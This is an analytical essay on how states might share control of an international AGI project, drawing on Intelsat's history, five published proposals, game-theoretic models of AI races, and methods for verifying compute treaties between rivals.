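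Contracts went to the best offer. The manager tried to spread them in proportion to members' shares only when offers were comparable in quality, price and timing, a much weaker rule than the *juste retour* of the fighter programmes. Under the treaty, members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. The committee was to seek fair licensing terms for any background knowledge members needed to use those inventions. These rights were narrower than the free access to all inventions that Forethought describes. The agreement also excluded rocket technology. Because a rocket that launches a satellite can also carry a warhead, this was the knowledge that, on Powell's theory, states would guard most closely.

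America's partners accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The committee had to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink by then, so the Europeans gave up influence at first, expecting to bargain from a stronger position later.

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (INTELSAT, 1969) lists membership, the scope of services, structure and voting on that committee's agenda. The final terms suggest what other members had objected to most. They tied members' shares to their use of the system but capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used it. Intelsat took over management from Comsat in a transition that lasted until 1979.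 Each country got one vote in a new assembly. The United States had wanted to keep a ban on separate regional systems, but the new agreement let members set them up through an agreed procedure. The agreement, which negotiators based on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, took effect in February 1973.

### What kept Intelsat together

The promise of new terms gave unhappy members a reason to wait. A government that disliked Comsat's role in 1965 could leave at once, or stay four more years and then bargain from a stronger position. But the treaty set no penalty for delay, and the interim terms stayed in force until members replaced them. The signatories had hoped to finish by January 1970 but took three years longer, and Comsat kept its role during that time. The United States may have accepted the new terms because a failed conference would have embarrassed it in front of the countries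 it was trying to impress.

Members could also measure how much each of them used the system. Intelsat charged for each unit of satellite use, and part of the charge repaid the members' capital in proportion to their shares. If that part brought in $20 million a year, a member with 5 per cent of the shares would get $1 million back. If it also accounted for 5 per cent of the use, it would have paid in $1 million and would break even. If its use rose to 8 per cent, it would pay in $1.6 million, and the extra $600,000 would go to members that used the system less. Under the permanent terms, a member that used more would also get a larger share. Members had little reason to suspect each other of hidden gains, since using the network more meant paying more.

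This measure was still open to dispute. The first shares were based on estimates of international telephone traffic, but they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share, because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico qualified.

Intelsat survived partly because of its clever terms, but also because its members at first had no good alternative. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Rich countries lost interest in a shared system once regional satellites and fibre-optic cables gave them good alternatives in the 1980s and 1990s. The end of the Cold War also removed much of America's reason for supporting the system. Lieshout's argument about outside options fits both Intelsat's long life and its end.

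An AI project could meter use in a similar way if it kept the model on its own servers. It could count tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, or the GPU hours spent on each member's requests. But one minute of telephone traffic is worth about as much as another, whereas a member might use a million tokens to answer routine customer questions or to find flaws in another country's computer networks. The member that used the system least might therefore gain the most. Metering would also miss anything a member did with its own copy of the weights or with training methods its engineers had learned.

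Armed forces mostly built their own satellite networks for secret traffic, so Intelsat's members never had to divide the most sensitive military gains. Partners who share a general-purpose model could not separate military gains from the rest so easily. They could still meter each partner's use to divide the running costs, but usage would be a poor guide to which partners were gaining an advantage over the others.

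### Five plans

The plan closest to Intelsat is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which the philosopher William MacAskill also posted as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). A group of democracies would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban frontier training runs outside the project. They would start with interim terms, and permanent ones would be due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

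In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a highly secure facility as the world's only site for developing advanced AI. They suggested banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) everywhere else, a limit of about a twentieth of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. They set aside the question of whether governments would agree.

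*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) proposed a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be middle powers that have some of the talent, data and compute they need but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. The paper's lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its roughly 30 contributors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

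In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States lead a partnership of allied governments and companies. His model is the F-35, an American fighter that allies helped to pay for in return for contracts and tiered access. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed open global investment, which would leave development to companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them.

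| | Forethought | Hausenloy and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Nine founders led by the US; later others, even China | As many states as possible, perhaps led by the US and China | Middle powers | The US, its allies and large companies | Investors anywhere, perhaps with a limit for each country |
| Who pays | Members and outside investors | Member states | Members, in money, compute, data or staff | Governments, companies and investors | Shareholders, perhaps with subsidies |
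| Who holds the weights | Each founder holds an encrypted part | The central facility | Founders decide; licences to members assumed | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | The company |
| Who decides | By equity, with 52% for the US; two-thirds for major decisions | Not specified | Not specified; appointed leaders run daily work | The US, after consulting the others | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes of share |
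| Who gains | Shareholders by equity; 10% reserved for countries in good standing | All members, equitably | Members, perhaps in line with contributions | The US most; others get access | Shareholders, and governments that tax them |
| How a member leaves | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | It withdraws, on unspecified terms | It sells its shares |
| What stops the host from seizing the project | Split weights, kill switches, half the compute outside the US | A neutral site | Several sites | Allies could withhold money and supplies | Property law, pledges by the host, data centres abroad |

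Intelsat's treaty let a member leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, including a share of the future costs of contracts already signed. None of the plans for a government-run AI project has a comparable rule, and one would be hard to write. In Forethought's plan, members promise not to train frontier systems on their own. If that promise still bound a member after it left, the member would have no way to replace what it gave up, and leaving would be hard to justify. But if the promise ended on departure, any member with enough chips could end the project's monopoly by resigning. The founders would also have to decide whether a departing member could keep its part of the weights.

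Selling shares, as in Bostrom's plan, is much simpler. But other investors would also hear of a threat to the company, and the price would fall before most shareholders could sell. A government that sold in time would get money but lose its say over the system it had worried about.

### How much a vote is worth

Forethought's voting rules are the most detailed. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies could hold equity but not vote. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

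The United States could take ordinary decisions alone, as in the early Intelsat. Major decisions, such as which company to hire or when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, barely enough. But if nobody had yet bought the last 23 per cent and the reserved shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, about 78 per cent, and could take major decisions alone too.

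To guard against this, the plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. The attached draft treaty omits that requirement, although it is the allies' best protection in the early years, when the founders would make the most important choices.

Belfield doubts that the United States would accept any formal vote by others. He expects it to consult its allies and then decide. Their influence would come from raising objections and from being able to withdraw. A partner that supplies something every year would therefore have more influence than one that makes its whole contribution at the start. The Netherlands could threaten to stop supplying the machines that chip makers continually need. Britain would mainly contribute AI talent under Belfield's plan, and its researchers might not come home if their government withdrew.

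### What would stop the host

The Manhattan Project is the worst precedent for a junior partner. As Belfield recounts, Britain and Canada handed over research and some scientists to the American effort to build an atomic bomb. They had no part in its decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

Forethought's plan would make a repeat harder by splitting the encrypted weights among the founders. One method in the plan, secret sharing, divides a secret into parts so that nobody can recover it without combining enough of them. This protects a stored copy, but a data centre has to put the weights into a usable form to run the model, and half of the project's compute would be in the United States. A host that took control of a running data centre might not need the other founders' parts.

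The kill switches are meant for that situation. Every founder could use them to shut down the data centres, though they could not erase a copy that someone had already taken. A founder might also use its switch by mistake or let a hacker use it. If each of nine founders had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be nearly 9 per cent. Requiring any three founders to act together would cut this to less than 1 in 10,000 if the mistakes were independent, but three governments would then have to agree in time to stop a seizure. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept such switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

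Dependence on allies may restrain the host better than any switch, at least for a while. The United States relies on ASML in the Netherlands and the chip maker TSMC in Taiwan, and it can't currently replace either. Suppose the project yields 100 a year and the host receives 52. If the host seizes the project, it gets all 100 in the first year, but its allies then stop supplying it and the yield falls to 40 a year. The host gains by seizing the project if it looks less than five years ahead, and loses if it looks further. But if it has built enough factories of its own to keep the yield at 60, it gains however far ahead it looks.

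The allies' protection could therefore weaken just as the project succeeds. Forethought notes that the allies' leverage might end if America built its own chip industry or already had enough chips to develop AGI. An advanced AI system might also help the host design replacements for what its allies supply. Intelsat's junior partners were in a better position, because the American lead was shrinking and they could expect to become stronger with time.

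Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting MAGIC in a neutral country like Singapore, which would keep the strongest member from also being the host. But a small host could not defend the world's only advanced AI laboratory against a large state determined to take it. The partnership of middle powers would use a few core sites, so each host would have less to seize. The partners would still need a rule for what happens to the compute in a country that leaves.

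Bostrom relies instead on property rights, which courts and governments have long experience with. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to defend the company. The host would also promise not to nationalise it, and other governments could seize data centres on their own territory if the host broke its word. These measures protect ownership better than access. When the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, a foreign shareholder in Anthropic would have kept the shares but lost the use of the model.

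### Why money may not remove the fear

The reserve in Forethought's plan is a clear case of what *Sharing the AI Windfall* calls benefit-sharing, as opposed to power-sharing. Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1 per cent of their combined population would own about 0.08 per cent of the project. On a profit of $1 trillion, that country would receive roughly $760 million. If it stayed outside the project, it would have no say in what the system could do or when the system was released.

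Such a payment could be worth a great deal to a poor country that was never going to build a frontier system, but it may be worth little to a government that fears the project's owners. Suppose a country values its own AI programme at 30, and the host offers it 10 a year for five years to give the programme up. The offer is worth 50 if the host keeps paying. But if the country thinks that after two years the host will be too strong to be held to its promise, it counts on only 20 and refuses.

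The host could instead pay 16 a year, so that it has paid 32 before the promise becomes doubtful. That settles the argument over money, but a host strong enough to stop paying may also be strong enough to take the money back or to dictate terms on trade or territory. Forethought's draft includes a commitment not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but Forethought's study of Intelsat lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce such commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

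A veto, a kill switch or a copy of the weights addresses the fear more directly because it gives the weaker partner a way to enforce the bargain. But it also worries the stronger partner. An ally with a veto can block a decision that the host considers urgent, or demand something in return for its consent, and an ally with a copy of the weights can lose them to a spy.

Bostrom compares how widely different plans would spread gains and influence. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else at 0.96. The gap is small, and the calculation treats all shares as if they carried equal influence. But in his own example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on their class, and the classes with more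 votes might be open only to citizens of approved countries. A foreign investor could then receive a fair part of the profits but have almost no influence.

### Speed, theft and national champions

Forethought cites Intelsat in reply to critics of joint programmes, who often say that committees are too slow for AI. Intelsat's founders reached their agreement two years after the American law of 1962, launched a satellite eight months later and covered the whole world by 1969. They moved quickly because there were only a few parties and they left the hardest questions for later. Some of the speed also came from a company acting alone, since Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. Settling the hard questions took members four years from the first conference until the new terms came into force, much longer than a leading AI model stays at the frontier.

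Forethought proposes hiring an existing company, which would save the time needed to build a new laboratory. But the company's engineers would learn more from the work than anyone else, even if the project owned the results. According to Khanna and colleagues' theory of learning races, the company's home country would then gain a private benefit that is not reflected in its equity.

More partners also mean more people who could steal the weights or sell secrets. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Several Americans spied on the project too, so keeping allies out would not have prevented spying. Belfield points out that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies, and he proposes putting the AI clusters on American soil, protected by American security agencies.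 That would also increase the host's control, which the allies have most reason to fear.

Strict security also burdens staff. Those at many government sites work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones, and some need permission to travel to a conference. Hausenloy and colleagues would add contracts that stop scientists from working on similar projects after they leave. The middle-power plan, by contrast, depends on attracting researchers who dislike secretive companies and want transparency. Those researchers could be disappointed if the plan's models became valuable enough to need the same security.

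National champions may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, because a government with a promising AI company of its own can see a joint laboratory as a competitor. France has Mistral to fall back on, as Dassault had the Rafale. Abecassis and colleagues reply that separate national efforts duplicate expensive infrastructure and still fall behind. They propose that the partnership train a general model that each country's companies could adapt and sell, much as private firms rely on public roads. A company that mainly adapts models would welcome this, but one that trains its own would give up part of its business.

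Belfield would let companies profit from the partnership and gradually draw them in by having the newest chips sold to the partnership first. He ranks an allied project above private and national ones for legitimacy, safety and peace, but below both for feasibility. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote his plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what their developers intend.

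### Can middle powers reach the frontier?

The plans that include the United States start with most of the world's compute, while the middle-power plan starts with very little. Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China had 231,000. The other six members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, had 79,000 between them, about 7 per cent of the American total.

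The plans for a shared frontier laboratory argue that a group that pools its money can still reach the frontier. They base this on projections of what the leading developer will spend.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Most expensive compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

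Governments that together spend tens of billions on a fighter jet could afford these sums. But the figures cover only one training run and one cluster, and a developer also pays for staff, failed experiments and the next attempt. The projections may also be low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Dario Amodei expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own figure for that year. They also urge caution about their numbers because their method has significant limitations.

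In 2024, according to Belfield, the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, inspired by CERN, the European physics laboratory. The public resources announced so far for EFAI are a small fraction of that. The blueprint also counted on five European gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but companies have still been competing to build them. Even if they open on time, most of the chips will probably come from American companies, so the US government could slow the project without being a member.

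Abecassis and colleagues reply that a latecomer need not match American spending. They point to Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models came fairly close to the best for less money. Mistral has since become a weaker example, and Jonas Geiping and Paul Röttger were both pessimistic about Europe's chances after the Fable 5 order. But they were talking about Europe alone. A partnership that included Japan, South Korea and Canada would have more money and a much stronger position in the chip supply chain.

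Talent is a better argument for the middle powers, though the blueprint's main statistic makes it look stronger than it is. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes anyone born in France or India who has spent a whole career in California. Citation counts also favour older work, and the people who know how to run today's largest training jobs may not be on the list. A better test would be to ask leading engineers at American laboratories what salary, compute and freedom would persuade them to move.

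Combining the partners' machines would help less than their total number of chips suggests. Abecassis and colleagues expect members to train some models across several sites. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. The DiLoCo training method may reduce the delay, but its developers also tested it on small models. The blueprint therefore keeps a few large sites, and their hosts would have more bargaining power.

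Open models, which anyone can download for free, make the question harder for the partnership. According to the blueprint, the best of them trail closed models by between three months and more than six. If a joint laboratory spent billions and finished a year behind the frontier, its members could have downloaded something better. Abecassis and colleagues answer that licences can restrict military use and that governments may stop companies from releasing the weights of more dangerous models. On this view, members would be paying for access to a model that nobody outside the partnership could cut off, which might justify the cost even if better models were usually available elsewhere.

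They also argue that members would gain skilled staff, better data and a stronger voice in negotiations even if they never reached the frontier. But they concede that only a competitive model would remove the dangers that led them to propose the partnership, dependence on foreign systems and weakness without them. How close to the frontier the model must be depends on its purpose. A hospital or tax office could manage with a year-old model if nobody could switch it off. A defence ministry facing an opponent with the newest system might find the same model of little use.

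## Rival states that cannot see each other's capabilities

The United States and China would have more trouble sharing an AI programme than any group of allies, because each would expect the other to use the results against it. They could build one laboratory together, as Hausenloy and colleagues' plan allows, or keep separate programmes and accept the same limits on both. Both arrangements depend heavily on what each side believes the other can already do. A government with a secret lead could sign a limit on new training and give up very little, so a government that wrongly suspected its rival of having such a lead might refuse a limit that would have protected it.

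Several researchers have used game theory to study this problem. Their models treat each state as a single decision-maker that knows what it wants, and nobody has tested these models on governments. They are still useful for working out which beliefs would lead two rivals to hold back and which would lead them to race.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how careful teams would be in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own system works,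 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But the cut also makes its system riskier, and because the team already had a one in two chance of winning, it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is µ/(2*e*). If µ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

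A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes almost no precautions, because otherwise its rival could overtake it by taking none. A leader that is 1 ahead can be completely safe. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

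| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but a government can hardly choose not to know how good its own systems are. It might be able to choose whether a rival sees them. Letting a rival see them increases the danger in the second row and reduces it in the third, where the teams are less hostile. In the second row, having five teams instead of two raises the chance of disaster under complete ignorance from zero to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals merge into joint projects, which would reduce both the number of teams and the hostility between them.

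In that model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where exp is the exponential function, the lead is the state's score minus its rival's, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 88 per cent when *m* is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which *m* is infinitely large.

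Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when states' capabilities are revealed, they compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions drastically if they learn they are close. Their equations imply the following chances of disaster for two states that can see each other's capabilities and consider defeat as bad as a disaster. A lead of 1 is the most the weaker state could make up by dropping every precaution.

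| Decisiveness (*m*) | Equal capabilities | One state ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |

Taking all possible gaps in capability together, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They expect decisiveness (*m*) to be high when a new technology extends an existing one, and low when success depends on finding an idea that works. If more chips reliably produce a better model, two governments that exchange honest figures and find they are level could be in serious danger.

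Secrecy has its own dangers, because a government may race against a rival that is far behind. The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, suggests that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

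Both race models leave out agreements between states. Two states that discovered they were equally capable would have a strong reason to negotiate as well as to cut corners.

### When interim gains favour restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. One country will reach AGI first and receive a payoff of *A*, and the other will receive *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, the danger this creates reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

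Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The table shows one country's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country alone accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| The rival alone accelerates | 30 | 10 |

When *c* is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 30, a country prefers the baseline pace as long as its rival keeps to it. The threshold between the two cases is *c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 20 here.

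Greater danger makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Given these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability *t* that its rival will hold back is at least 20/*c*. This is a version of Kydd's trust threshold. With *c* at 30, the country needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back, and with *c* at 50, only 40 per cent sure.

The countries in this game choose once, but real governments can change their minds every year and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let the race run for many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive. If it doesn't, each country gets *C* when both stay at baseline and *D* when both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. The countries agree to stay at baseline, and if one breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then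 on. The agreement lasts if

*c* + *p*(*C* − *D*)/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a country that cheats loses later, and the right side is what it gains immediately. Suppose *c* is 10, which produced a prisoner's dilemma in the single game, and that *C* is 5, *D* is 3 and *F* is 8. If *p* is 0.9, AGI is ten rounds away on average. The left side is then 28 and the right side is 6.5, so both countries hold back. If *p* is 0.5, AGI is two rounds away on average. The left side is then 12 and the right side is 12.5, so the agreement fails.

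Interim gains therefore favour restraint when both countries gain more from a calm market than from a race, and when AGI is probably some way off. A government could keep an agreement for years, then break it on hearing that AGI was close. The threat of retaliation also works only if each side can tell that the other has accelerated, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. They acknowledge that the countries in their model share the same estimates of every risk and reward, which American and Chinese officials may not.

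### The trust dilemma and the belief that would reverse it

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build artificial superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. They define superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Americans who want to race usually assume that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from it.

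If superintelligence is that powerful, China has reason to attack an American project before it is finished, and the United States has reason to attack a Chinese one. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be catastrophic for its owner too. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow the government they worked for. A state would benefit from winning only if it avoided all three dangers, so Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. The payoffs below are theirs, and a single change turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

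| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, if a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* to it and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*). Holding back is better if *t* is above one ninth, so even poor verification would be enough to make it the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at any level of trust.

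The two games differ only in what a state expects from racing alone. Suppose a safe victory is worth 20 and every other result of racing alone is worth nothing. A government that gives itself a 10 per cent chance of a safe victory values racing alone at 2 and is in a trust dilemma. If its advisers persuade it that the chance is above 50 per cent, it values racing alone at more than 10 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion would therefore reverse if a government were confident that its engineers could control the system and that its rival wouldn't attack.

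The low threshold also depends on treating defeat as hardly worse than a mutual race. If being at the mercy of a rival is worth −20 instead of 0, a state in the trust dilemma needs to be about 72 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Katzke and Futerman show how fear of defeat can lead a state to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will choose to build.

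Other researchers disagree about how far danger restrains a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma and argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race however large the shared catastrophe, because the winner's advantage is too large to risk by waiting. Abraham and colleagues' payoffs help explain how both could be right. Once a rival has accelerated, a country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so the size of the danger no longer affects its choice. Fear of a catastrophe can restrain a state only if the state believes that holding back would make the catastrophe less likely.

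### When a leader would sign a treaty

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate when two powers would keep a treaty on advanced AI. They set the value of the treaty to each side at 1. A state that breaks it starts a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability *P*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the treaty wins with probability *w*. Winning is worth *U*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. The state keeps the treaty if

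*U* × (1 − *P*) × *w* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, *U* is 1.5 and *P* is 0.1. They base *P* on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise that figure because the risk should be higher without international coordination. Breaking the treaty is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *w*, or 1.35*w*, so the state keeps the treaty unless it thinks its chance of winning, *w*, is above 74 per cent.

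A state deciding whether to sign makes the same comparison, but a leading state starts with a higher *w*. It may refuse equal terms but accept if the other side offers a concession, such as money, market access or a larger share of the permitted compute. The table shows how large the concession must be.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing if *P* = 0.1 | Concession needed | Value of racing if *P* = 0.25 | Concession needed |
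|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | None | 0.68 | None |
| 80% | 1.08 | More than 0.08 | 0.90 | None |
| 90% | 1.22 | More than 0.22 | 1.01 | More than 0.01 |

With *P* at 0.1, a laggard facing a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning can easily afford the concession. Racing is worth only 1.35 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the laggard. If it gives up 0.1 of its benefit from the treaty and the leader gains the same amount, the leader gets 1.1 and the laggard 0.9, and both do better than in a race. If *P* is above one third, no concession is needed, because even certain victory would not be worth the risk. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/*U*, but its formula gives 1 − 1/*U*.)

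Hidden capabilities can prevent such a bargain. If each government privately believes that it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each wants more than 1.08 from the treaty. Together they want more than 2.16 from a treaty worth only 2, so no concession can satisfy both. They would accept equal terms if each thought its chance was one half. Better information would therefore help them agree. But if the negotiations fail, Armstrong and colleagues' result still applies, and two states that have just learned how close they are may race more recklessly than before.

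The lagging state could also make a concession. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to another country than be destroyed by AI, and that giving both outcomes a value of 0 makes the treaty look too attractive. In their model, a leading state with a 70 per cent chance of winning values the race at 0.95 and signs the treaty. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, that state values the race at 1.03 and does not sign.

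### What each side could check

Once a treaty exists, a cheating state's chance of winning depends mostly on how long it can work before the other side notices. Aarne and Petrie argue that quick detection would keep that chance close to one half, well below the 74 per cent at which cheating becomes worthwhile in their example. Some things are much easier to detect than others, and the table ranks them from easiest to hardest.

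| What a state wants to know | Kind of evidence | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips the rival has, and how much power they use | Satellite images, electricity use, a register of chips and data centres | Low from a distance, moderate if inspectors count chips | Observation is possible now; a shared register would need an agreement |
| Whether it has carried out a large training run | Records from secure hardware on the chips; repeats of part of the work | Moderate to high | Early research |
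| What its models can do | Joint tests | High, because testers need access to the models | Allies have done it; a test cannot prove an upper limit |
| Whether it has a secret project | Intelligence, whistleblowers, supply chains | Low from a distance, very high if inspectors can go anywhere | In use now, but cannot prove that no project exists |
| What its researchers know about algorithms | Interviews, publications, research records | Very high | No accepted method |

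Verification starts with chips and power because a large data centre is hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman expect any superintelligence project to need enormous construction work visible to satellites. Aarne and Petrie would add checks at chip factories. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with and inspectors took apart one in every 1,000 devices made, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one tampered device. With 3,000 tampered devices, the chance would be 95 per cent.

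A state that knows how many chips its rival has still doesn't know what they are being used for. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Aarne and Petrie study, would put a small security processor beside each AI chip to confirm what the chip had computed, or to stop it from breaking agreed rules. The United States and China would each distrust a processor designed by the other, so Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their results differ. Either side could then trust the result without trusting the other's processor. They think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but existing commercial security chips probably aren't strong enough for a treaty between rivals.

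Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, are more cautious about readiness and describe methods for verifying how compute is used as being at an early stage. Methods that repeat parts of a training run, such as Proof-of-Learning, also need records that a rival is unlikely to share.

A rival would learn more about what a model can do from joint tests. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories. China and the United States could each admit the other's evaluators in the same way, but those evaluators would be working for a rival.

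Secret projects are easier to detect than algorithmic knowledge because a big project still needs chips, power and staff, which outsiders can look for. A training method may exist only in a few engineers' heads. This matters even for a treaty that limits only compute, because better algorithms can make a small training run as dangerous as a large one used to be. Suppose a treaty allows runs of up to 100 units and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year. After three years, a legal run could achieve what used to take 800 units. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states to monitor such limits and renegotiate them, though a government that had found better methods would have little reason to disclose that.

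### How inspection can give away an advantage

A state may refuse inspection even if it is keeping its promises. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that it is complying, but whatever else they see may help its rivals attack it or catch up with it. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare.

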